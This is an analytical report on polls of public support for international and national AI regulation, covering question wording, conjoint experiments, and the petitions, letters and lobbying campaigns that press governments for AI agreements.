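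Part of this increase may only reflect that people who care about monitoring are more willing to give a substantive answer. Comparing two substantive answers removes that problem. The coefficient for the US government was 0.111, or about 12% higher odds per rating point, so wanting more monitoring was more strongly associated with choosing a multinational partnership than with choosing the US government. The difference between the two coefficients implies that the odds of choosing the partnership over the US government rose by nearly half between ratings of 6 and 10. Sargent and colleagues report no test of whether that difference could be due to chance. Concern about Chinese leadership in AI, by contrast, was associated with choosing the US government or private firms.

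The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because wanting oversight of AI is different from fearing it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, support for regulating AI correlated positively with internationalism (0.23), while perceived risk had a slightly negative correlation with it. So people who think AI needs rules tend to be somewhat more willing to make rules with other countries, while people who are merely afraid of AI don't. The correlation of 0.23 may be too high, though. The survey measured both support for regulation and internationalism by asking whether people agreed with a statement, and some people agree with most statements a pollster reads to them. The question on risk offered a choice between opportunity and risk instead, so this habit would not have raised its correlation with internationalism in the same way.

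### Polls that offer no national alternative

Support for international governance is highest in polls that ask about it on its own. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports a YouGov survey that the campaign group commissioned in October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first AI safety summit. In the survey, 78% of British voters supported a global watchdog to regulate AI and 8% opposed one, while 60% supported a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI.

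Among people who had voted to leave the European Union, 81% supported the watchdog, compared with 85% of those who had voted to remain. Leave voters were more likely to support the treaty, by 69% to 60%. ControlAI infers that attitudes to existing international institutions don't predict attitudes to new ones for AI. That is hard to reconcile with the conjoint results, where internationalism mattered a great deal. The most likely reason is that YouGov asked Leave voters whether they supported a watchdog, but not whether they would prefer a British one. People who dislike giving up sovereignty can approve of a global body when the alternative appears to be nothing. Their approval is still useful to a government deciding whether to sign an agreement, because it suggests that AI has not become part of the dispute over Europe.

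The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, collected many survey results in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes the public in Britain and the United States as generally supportive of international governance, especially for safety and military uses. In October 2023, 62% of British adults and 52% of Americans supported a government-backed international institute to test whether powerful AI is safe. In August 2023, 57% of Americans felt that AI development should stop until there was a global ethical framework.

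British surveys in the review suggest that many people want more action both nationally and internationally. In September 2023, 64% thought that governments working together internationally were doing too little to regulate AI, and 60% thought the same of the British government. When an earlier survey asked who should be most responsible for the safe use of AI, 41% of Britons chose an independent regulator and 23% chose international standards bodies. Support for international bodies is high when people can approve of every option, but lower when they must choose one institution.

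One poll of US voters in the review, conducted in July 2023 by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, compared support for international and national AI regulation directly. It found that 41% preferred international regulation, 24% preferred national regulation, 12% wanted neither and 23% were unsure. For military AI, 60% supported international regulation similar to that for nuclear weapons. By contrast, Lundgren and Tallberg found a near-tie between international and national rules among Americans in December 2025.

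The two surveys differ too much to establish that Americans' support for international rules fell in the two and a half years between them. The pollsters of 2023 gave arguments for and against each option, which Dreksler and colleagues warn could have changed the answers, and they interviewed voters, not all adults. A direct question also draws attention to the level of governance, whereas a conjoint experiment makes respondents weigh it against safety. Support may still have fallen, as rivalry with China became a larger part of the debate.

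### Which international body?

People who want international rules still have to trust somebody to make them, and the first large American survey on the subject found little such trust. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Although 82% agreed that AI or robots need careful management, no organization listed in the survey had the confidence of a majority to manage AI in the public interest. Technology companies did better than most, with 41% expressing a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in them.

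Americans in 2018 had little faith in either the United Nations or their own federal government. According to Dreksler and colleagues, 28% had confidence in the UN, which came near the bottom, and 26% in the federal government. More of them, 38%, had confidence in an intergovernmental research organisation such as CERN, perhaps because it sounded scientific and not political. Zhang and Dafoe cite another survey from the same year in which half of Americans did not know, or would not say, who should decide how developers design and use AI. The "none of the above" answers of 2025 suggest that the public had still not settled the matter after seven years of news about AI.

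Zhang and Dafoe also found an early sign that people saw AI as a worldwide issue. They described 13 problems, from biased hiring software to a US-China arms race, and asked how likely each was to affect large numbers of people within ten years. For 11 of them, Americans thought people around the world were more likely to be affected than people in the United States. The differences were mostly small, and the largest was 7.6 percentage points, for autonomous weapons. But people can believe that a problem exists in many countries without believing that it spreads from one to another, and only problems that spread make international rules necessary.

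*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, a later study by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, presents early results from a conjoint experiment with 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. The experiment took an international agreement as given, and respondents compared versions that differed in how many of 195 countries joined (40, 80, 120 or 160), who led the drafting (the UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together), how strongly the terms would be enforced, and which problem the agreement covered.

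People cared most about having many countries take part. They also preferred some form of enforcement to none, and in all six countries they preferred the UN as leader. The UN scored poorly in the American survey of 2018, but people can have little confidence in it and still prefer it to a rival power, or to any single power. The experiment included no proposal for national rules, so the results show what sort of international agreement people would favour if there were one, not how many people want one.

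Gallego and colleagues found another mismatch between people's fears and the international agreements they support. Respondents' most common top concerns were autonomous weapons and job losses, but in the experiment, agreements to protect user data won more support than agreements on either. The researchers aren't sure why, but suggest that people may expect rules on data to work better. If so, people want international rules where they think rules can work, which may not be where they are most afraid. This would also qualify the finding on military AI, because people may prefer international to national rules for weapons but doubt that an agreement would hold.

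### Support for cooperation in general

Internationalism predicts who wants international AI rules better than fear does, so it matters how widespread it is. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) reports a poll of 36,405 adults in 34 countries, conducted by the research company Focaldata in August and September 2025. Across the sample, 55% agreed that their country should cooperate on global challenges even if it meant compromising on some national interests. The question is similar to the one Lundgren and Tallberg used to identify internationalists.

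Support for cooperation was 52% in Britain, 55% in Germany, 64% in Brazil, 70% in South Africa and 81% in India. These are the five countries that favoured international AI rules in the conjoint experiment, and the three with the most support for cooperation favoured them most strongly. Support for cooperation was higher in the United States (61%) and China (68%) than in Britain or Germany, yet neither public favoured international rules for AI. This fits the link that Lundgren and Tallberg draw to the two countries' dominance in AI, though two countries are weak evidence for a general rule.

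Focaldata asked about cooperation on 17 issues, but AI was not among them. The closest was cybersecurity and digital governance, where 88% thought international cooperation important, though no issue scored below 80%. People's own lives seemed to affect their answers more than the subject did. Of those optimistic about their national economy, 66% supported cooperation even if it required some national sacrifices, compared with 48% of the pessimists. If AI causes large job losses, people could become more worried about it and less willing to cooperate with other countries over it.

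Support also shrank when people had to choose between national interests and compromise. Given two opposing statements, 46% said their country should pursue its own interests even when other countries disagree, and 44% preferred to compromise. On another question, the largest group, 37%, said international cooperation was important but should not override national interests, while 28% called it essential.

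## Does that support survive costs and changes of wording?

American pollsters have asked about rules for advanced AI in many ways, and most have found majority support for some kind of oversight, though the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. Most of the questions concern American rules, but the answers are also relevant to international ones, because a government that joined an AI agreement would have to accept limits at home, and its voters would bear the cost.

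### One survey, many majorities

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The pollsters asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The table summarises the questions, which the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives in full.

| What voters chose or supported | For oversight | Against | Did voters read an argument against it? |
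|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 78% | 8% | No |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | Yes |
| A focus on safety review rather than AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | Yes |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, rather than light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | Yes |
| A formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | Yes |
| Required review rather than voluntary review | 65% | 22% | No |
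| Standards led by government rather than companies | 62% | 24% | Yes |
| Government tests for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Yes |

The policies differ in substance as well as wording, so wording alone doesn't explain the 19-point range. A voter can want mandatory tests without wanting the government to write the standards. The pollsters described the most popular option as a way to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control, and mentioned no drawback. For the least popular, they told voters that critics feared government influence over companies and slower American development. But such arguments don't seem to explain much of the range. Support averaged 66% on the six questions that included a critics' argument, and was 78% and 65% on the two that didn't.

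Support may also depend on who does the overseeing. Democrats favoured oversight more than Republicans did in all five questions that made voters choose between two approaches, but more Republicans (65%) than Democrats (56%) supported government tests for national security risks. Some Democrats may not have wanted the Trump administration to do the testing.

The institute's questions on data centres isolate much better how the alternative offered affects support. When voters had to choose between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the other option was to allow data centres with safeguards on their AI systems, support for the same ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the safeguards. Choosing the ban in the first question and the safeguards in the second would be consistent for someone who prefers a regulated data centre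 to none, and none to an unregulated one.

Support for banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe fell even further. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. At least 42% of voters (63 minus 21) therefore chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. Supporters and opponents of a ban treaty could each truthfully cite one of these results.

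### Easy agreement and uncertain opinions

The survey's highest figures came from three agree-or-disagree statements. Among voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

Some of this support may come from agreement bias, which is some people's habit of agreeing with most statements. Pollsters can measure it by giving half the sample the opposite statement. Suppose that 20% of people agree with everything, and that 70% of the rest want AI to have an off switch. Then 76% will agree that AI should have one, and 44% will agree that it should not. These add up to 120%, and the extra 20 points are the people who agree with everything. The AI Policy Institute did not use opposite statements,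 so nobody can say how much of the 86% comes from agreement bias.

The three statements also mentioned no cost. An off switch could mean anything from withdrawing access to a model to cutting the power to a data centre, and the AI Policy Institute acknowledges that it did not specify a mechanism. The statement about Congress combined two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should ensure someone deals with it, so voters who accepted only one could not answer accurately.

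Measured support is much lower when people tick items on a list. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a survey from the same month in which adults ticked every AI policy they would ask policymakers to adopt. The most popular, a tax-and-dividend idea, was ticked by 39.9%, though only 8.7% ticked the option of doing nothing. People may leave a box empty because they are indifferent or in a hurry, so lists probably understate support as much as bare statements overstate it.

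A pollster who doesn't offer a "don't know" option may also get opinions that people have made up on the spot. *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation* (Smeltz and El Baz, 2025) reports a survey of 1,022 adults that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos ran in June 2025. Asked about regulation of advanced technologies like AI and quantum computing, 44% said there was not enough, 11% said just enough, 7% said too much, and 37% said they didn't know enough to say.

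A year later, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, with only 1% unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, the two surveys' results are almost the same, at 71% in the Chicago Council's and 69% in Annenberg's. Most of the gap between the Chicago Council's 44% and Annenberg's 68% could therefore come from people who would have said they had no view if the pollsters had made that easy. The mention of quantum computing, which 79% of the Chicago Council's respondents were unfamiliar with, probably also raised the number who didn't know.

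However, people don't make up all their opinions on AI when surveyed. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the United States and 0.55 for new data centres in their area. Answers about AI's impact were about as stable as answers to a factual question, how often people used AI, for which the correlation was 0.66.

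Annenberg did not ask about international rules, and people may have less settled views on who should govern AI than on whether anyone should. In the first round of interviews, a third of respondents were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead.

### Campaign polls and independent polls

Sponsors can influence a poll without being dishonest, by choosing what to ask, what to explain beforehand and which result to put in the headline. Longterm Wiki's *AI Policy Institute* (2026) describes the institute as a research and advocacy group that seeks political solutions to catastrophic risks from AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has also commissioned a survey.

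Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development. In the same survey, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The people in that 64% who would wait would want a very different treaty from those who would never allow it.

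Respondents first read short definitions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. This was a reasonable precaution, since the Future of Life Institute found that just under half of them could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive people. But the survey therefore measured what people thought after an introduction by a campaign group, which may differ from what they would have said without it. The wording of another question practically implied its answer. Two-thirds of respondents thought advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm if companies developed it without proper safeguards, but safeguards are "proper" only if they prevent such harm.

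Pollsters with no campaign to support have also found large majorities for regulation, so campaign groups have not manufactured this support. Balara (2026) reports a Fox News Poll from May 2026 in which 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Campaign groups and other pollsters also find similar levels of general worry. The AI Policy Institute found that 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, and the Chicago Council found 51% of adults on the concerned side a year earlier.

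Their polls may be less reliable about particular groups of people. The AI Policy Institute recruited its sample from online panels that anyone can join, and found that concern rose steeply with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. Annenberg, whose panel is randomly selected to represent the population, found that 47% of respondents under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with only 30% of those 65 and over. The questions differ, but Pew's surveys, which also use random selection, likewise show young adults becoming more worried than older ones. Young people who volunteer for online surveys may be unusually fond of technology.

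Wording affects answers most when the question is about international bodies. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, "international scientific organizations" came first, just ahead of national government agencies. When the Chicago Council asked who should be most responsible for regulating advanced technology, 26% chose a consortium of specialist researchers and academics, 21% chose the federal government and only 5% chose international organisations. The Chicago Council's results suggest that the Future of Life Institute's top answer was popular more for the word "scientific" than for the word "international". Americans might welcome an international scientific panel on AI, but that would not show that they want an international regulator.

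### When a rival could get ahead

Opponents of strict AI rules in Washington often argue that such rules would let China win the race to develop AI. Whether the public agrees depends partly on whether pollsters make people choose between strict rules and beating China.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. From 24 to 28 September 2026, people rated several government priorities separately. About 80% thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with countries like China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). These shares add up to well over 100%, so roughly a quarter of adults or more must have rated both highly, and the survey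 cannot show which of the two they would give up.

The share of Americans who consider leading in AI important also varies greatly with the response scale. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and another 34% thought it somewhat important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated American leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and calls this a "resounding yes" to the idea that America must win. A 6 is just above the midpoint of that scale, so RAND's 72% is more comparable with the 77% in Pew's survey who thought leadership at least somewhat important than with the 43%.

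The share of people giving the strongest answer also differs. In RAND's survey, 37% gave the highest rating, a 10, while Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) shows 22% choosing "extremely important". Enthusiasm for the race may have faded in the year between the surveys, or people may find it easier to pick a 10 than the word "extremely".

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling company Change Research ran in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that could mean ceding the American lead to China. Among Republicans, supporters of stricter rules outnumbered opponents, though by a smaller margin than among other voters. The company had found a similar majority in March 2025, even though most voters then also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's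 progress.

The Politico Poll of September 2026 was less clear. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes its main finding that, although 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and potentially fall behind, to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to put a high priority on staying ahead.

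The 63% may suggest more fear than people feel. The Argument (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken a few months earlier, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Someone who puts the chance at one in twenty might call it a real possibility but would not call it likely. Few voters treated AI as an emergency, even among the 27%. Only 6% of all voters named it as one of their two most important issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Since so many people who think a catastrophe likely still care more about other issues, it is less surprising that some who consider it only possible would rather not slow down.

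The Change Research and Politico results probably differ more because of their wording than because of the five months between the surveys. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken in the same month as Politico's, a large majority still put safety ahead of the American lead. Change Research asked about stricter rules, which people can hope will make AI safer without delaying it much. Politico asked about slowing down, which is a drawback in itself. Reuters/Ipsos put the word "safely" in one of its options, and few people like to choose an option that sounds less safe.

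"Ceding the lead" also differs from "falling behind" because a country that cedes its lead may still be level with its rival. Few Americans told Pew that their country was ahead of China in AI, so giving up the lead might have seemed a small loss to them.

To choose between these explanations, a pollster would have to randomly assign the different wordings within one sample. Until someone does, the Politico result is probably the better guide to how people would react to a strict limit on advanced AI, since such a limit would slow development. Change Research's result is better evidence of support for regulation whose effect on the race is uncertain.

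### Would people accept limits that also bound China?

These questions tested whether Americans would hold back alone, or how much they valued being ahead. None asked people to imagine that China would accept the same limits, although an agreement would aim to restrain both countries at once. A person could reasonably refuse to slow down while China continued but agree to slow down if China did too.

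The AI Policy Institute came closer when it asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI. Voters favoured this by 55% to 26%, with 19% not sure. But they were judging an agreement that left out the main rival, because the argument in favour was about coordinating with allies and the argument against was that China would go on developing AI without restrictions.

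Twice as many voters supported this as opposed it, which is encouraging for advocates. Still, it was less popular than any of the eight forms of domestic oversight, and among Republicans the margin was only 49% to 33%. The questions on domestic oversight did not include the statement that China would be unrestricted, so the lower support could reflect either a dislike of international rules or the mention of China.

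Pollsters have asked voters about mutual restraint on nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* describes a YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken when the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons was about to expire. In the poll, 91% wanted the United States to negotiate a new agreement to maintain the limits or further reduce both countries' arsenals. Among Trump's voters, 85% thought the president should accept Russia's proposal to keep observing the treaty's limits for at least another year.

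This shows that Americans can overwhelmingly support an agreement with a rival they distrust, but not that they would support one on AI. Two advocacy groups paid for the poll. Americans had also lived with nuclear limits for decades, so keeping them meant no new sacrifice, and nuclear weapons don't offer the everyday benefits people expect from AI.

Support for mutual limits depends partly on whether people think the other side would comply. Suppose a voter gives a value of 10 to the United States and China both holding back, 4 to both racing, and 0 to only the United States holding back. This voter would reject acting alone, because 0 is less than 4, but would favour an agreement if they thought the chance of Chinese compliance was above 40%, since 40% of 10 is 4.

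More alarming news about AI might lower the value of the race from 4 to 2. The voter would still refuse to act alone but would now accept an agreement with a 20% chance of compliance. Fear could increase support for a treaty without changing answers to any of the questions pollsters have asked about falling behind China. Convincing inspections could have the same effect by making compliance seem more likely. The example is simplified, and real voters may also care about sovereignty or dislike dealing with China, but it shows why polls about acting alone are a poor substitute for polls about an agreement.

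### What a good test would ask

A better poll would describe an agreement specific enough for people to object to. It would name the body in charge, such as a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and state its powers. Respondents might read that its inspectors could enter large data centres, including those in the United States, and that member states would stop companies from training AI systems above a certain size. They would also read about the drawbacks, such as a delay of several years in new medical uses of AI and lower profits for American companies.

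The pollsters would then vary what China does. A random third of respondents would read that China had joined and accepted inspections, another third that it had joined but refused them, and the rest that it had stayed out. Any difference in support between the first two groups would show how much verification matters to people, and the third group would show how many would want the agreement without China. Even with ideal random samples, the pollsters would need about 1,600 people in each group, more than the AI Policy Institute's whole sample, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points between two groups.

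Respondents would also need realistic alternatives, including an equally strict American law, no new rules and an easy way to say they don't know. The pollsters should randomize the order of the options and ask how much the issue would affect people's votes. They should interview the same people again some months later, after showing them the best arguments from both sides, because opponents of a real treaty would have at least that long to campaign against it.

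## Who turns public concern into demands on governments?

People who worry about AI rarely have a particular agreement in mind. Before a government can respond, somebody has to decide what to ask for and take that request to people in office. García Martínez, who briefs politicians for ControlAI, recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that a British politician interrupted a briefing to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now brings up possible next steps earlier in each meeting.

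So far, scientists, former officials and a few small campaign groups have made most of the specific requests. In public, they first asked companies to hold back and later asked states to reach an agreement with one another. In meetings with legislators, though, campaigners still mostly ask for national laws.

### From companies to states

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the main developers, with governments imposing a moratorium only if the companies did not act quickly. By early May, 27,565 people had signed, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

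The request was international only in that it covered labs everywhere. The signatories also wanted governments to create new regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and make companies liable for harm, but a single country could do all of that. They proposed no treaty or international body. No leading developer paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. The number of signatures is only a rough guide to support for the request. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) acknowledges that some signatories did not fully agree with the letter and that people maliciously added false names to an early version of the list.

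The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign that letter, but two months later they signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Other signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and academics from China and Russia. The signatories declared in one sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not ask anyone to take action.

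The statement's organisers wanted to create common knowledge, in which people believe something, know that others believe it, and know that those others know this too. An expert who privately fears extinction may keep quiet to avoid ridicule, but speak up once it is clear that respected colleagues share the fear. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded that his government was looking at the statement carefully, and about a week later he announced that Britain would host the first AI safety summit. The timing suggests some influence, though the success of ChatGPT and Sunak's hope that Britain would lead in AI could also explain the summit.

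Later appeals addressed states directly. In February 2024, the Future of Life Institute and The Elders, a group of former world leaders, published a letter asking heads of government to deal with four threats, including ungoverned AI. On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the much more specific *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. Its signatories urged governments to agree internationally on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but left the choice of those lines to scientists and diplomats.

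This was the most international of the four main appeals in both its demand and its signatories. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including former presidents of Colombia, Ireland and Peru. The Chinese signatories include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the AI company Z.ai. OpenAI's chief scientist signed too, but the organisers' list of prominent names includes no sitting head of government and no chief executive of a leading American AI company. The organisers say they had contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in the first six months. By early December 2026, weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement.

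One month after the red lines call, the Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (full text in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The first signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures, nearly five times as many as the pause letter had in May 2023.

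The statement doesn't specify who should impose the prohibition. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed it, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should ban superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it globally. Stuart Russell, who also signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Because the signatories describe the proposal differently, a government that wanted to satisfy them would have trouble knowing what they had asked for.

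The statement's condition of public buy-in was new. It would give the public a veto, because the prohibition would continue until the public accepted superintelligence, even if scientists agreed it was safe. But the statement doesn't specify which public, or how to measure its consent. The institute released a poll of Americans with the statement, but people in India or China would live with the consequences too. Any poll's result would also depend on the alternatives it offered, as in earlier polls on bans.

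Demands likely shifted towards states partly because the voluntary pause failed. A company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors. A national law solves this problem among companies in one country, but only an agreement between countries can solve it among companies in several. Some legislators are pursuing both. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an American bill of September 2026 that would ban superintelligence and direct the United States to seek international agreements against it.

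### Lobbying legislators

ControlAI began briefing British politicians in late 2024, with no contacts in Parliament. It asked each of them to support a short statement that repeats the experts' 2023 warning about extinction and calls for the binding regulation of powerful AI that the British government had promised. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reported 16 supporters in February 2025. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza) counted 125 by May 2026, of whom 93 sat at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About half of the politicians who had not signed before meeting ControlAI did so afterwards. lgonza acknowledges a conflict of interest as a member of a group that works with ControlAI.

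Staff and MPs who saw the statement early warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but the word stayed in. The organisers of the red lines call left it out because they thought it would put off most heads of state and organisations. Both decisions may have been sensible. A backbench MP risks less by signing an alarming statement than a former president who still works with governments, and the red lines organisers needed support from countries where few politicians had discussed extinction.

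ControlAI's early growth fits the idea of common knowledge. García Martínez writes that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, and that after 40 or 50 the campaign began to spread by itself as supporters introduced colleagues. Voters seem to have contributed much less. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians and journalists, and lgonza estimates that these directly produced five to ten parliamentary supporters, or 4–8% of the total. García Martínez gives the emails more credit for making the problem salient to MPs. Even so, most of these politicians signed after a professional campaigner explained the issue to them, which is different from a government yielding to angry voters.

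The politicians mainly supported British legislation. In March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI also wants an international prohibition, and the House of Lords debated an international moratorium in January 2026. But García Martínez thinks such an agreement will first require much wider awareness in Britain and other countries.

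In Canada, ControlAI's request is more directly international. It wants the government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that prohibits superintelligence, and it has support from Conservative and Bloc Québécois MPs and several senators. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) credits the group's work with leading to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. By March 2026, ControlAI's staff had briefed 279 lawmakers in all, along with more than 90 US congressional offices.

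PauseAI, a network of volunteer groups, combines lobbying with protest. According to *One Year of PauseAI UK*, its British branch proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, sent a memo to every MP beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. This is ordinary lobbying, but it means an MP's speech about public fears of AI is not always independent evidence of those fears.

### Petitions, protests and unusual messengers

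A British petition shows how little a popular idea can achieve without organisation. Woolley's *Seek a global ban on superintelligence* asked the government to pursue a ban through a global agreement. In June 2026 it had 63 signatures, far short of the 10,000 needed for a government response and the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate. The low count probably reflects poor publicity more than public opinion, since most Britons support a ban when pollsters ask them, and few can have known that the petition existed.

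Street protests have also been small, at least where the demand was clearly international. About 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November 2026 to ask Germany to start negotiating an AI agreement with other EU members and partners such as Britain, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). Later that month, hundreds marched in London for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. In the United States, protesters in a nationwide action on 20 October called for a freeze on rapid AI development. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes this as a call for regulation by Congress.

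Religious leaders can bring the demand for governance to people who pay little attention to AI scientists. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence include Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, and two American evangelical leaders, Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore. Moore called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous, and better safety tests would not answer the moral objection. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* notes that Moore was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. Officials in Washington may therefore listen to him when they would not listen to most AI campaigners, although the White House was openly hostile to such warnings at the time.

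Current and former AI company staff are influential because they know the technology and often have money or careers to lose by speaking. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, signed the red lines call and endorsed ControlAI's Canadian statement. The organisers of the American protest put AI workers' warnings on their website. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026), a congresswoman asks how many more engineers and scientists must warn of catastrophe before Congress regulates the industry. Like the protesters, she responds to a danger to all of humanity by demanding American rules.

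### Do campaigns express opinion or create it?

British polls suggest that much of the support existed before the lobbying began. In October 2023, about a year before ControlAI started its briefings, YouGov found 60% support for a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) again found 60% support, this time for prohibiting such systems, among 2,344 adults in January 2025. The questions were not identical, and ControlAI commissioned both polls. But its campaign had hardly started by the second poll, so it seems unlikely to have produced either figure. ControlAI's contribution was to give politicians a statement to sign.

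Campaigners also interpret the opinions they collect, and sometimes overstate them. When the Future of Life Institute released its American poll with the Statement on Superintelligence, its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll had found that 5% supported unregulated development. The other 95% included everyone who was unsure and people who wanted strict rules but might accept a well-regulated race. A fairer figure would have been the 64% who wanted to delay or forbid superhuman AI.

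It is harder to tell whether the appeals themselves made people more worried. Both appeals of 2023 coincided with that year's jump in American concern, but so did the spread of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found a massive increase in news coverage of AI after ChatGPT's release, but its method cannot establish causes. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) describes another study in which coverage spiked around both technical breakthroughs and policy debates. The pause letter came about a week after GPT-4, so the two belong to the same spike.

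The effect of the 2025 appeals is slightly easier to isolate, because no product launch as striking as ChatGPT's coincided with them. The Future of Life Institute reports that outlets worldwide, including Fox and *The Guardian*, covered its October statement, but Pew's measure of American concern hardly changed. The appeals don't seem to have made many more Americans worried about AI in daily life, though they may have changed what people who were already worried asked for, or made politicians more willing to speak.

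Headlines that present AI as a catastrophic risk can make readers more concerned about catastrophic risks. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports this result from three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, in which others saw headlines that described AI's present harms or emphasised its benefits. However, the researchers measured concern soon after people had read a headline, and in ordinary life people see competing headlines and forget most of them.

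### Do the companies want rules that favour them?

Critics have long suspected the motives of company heads who warn about AI. Saying that a product could end humanity also advertises its power. Companies may also seek regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it to its own advantage. A licence that requires expensive safety tests, for example, would burden a start-up much more than OpenAI. Slowing others down could also help a company that is behind. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and launched a rival AI company, xAI, that July.

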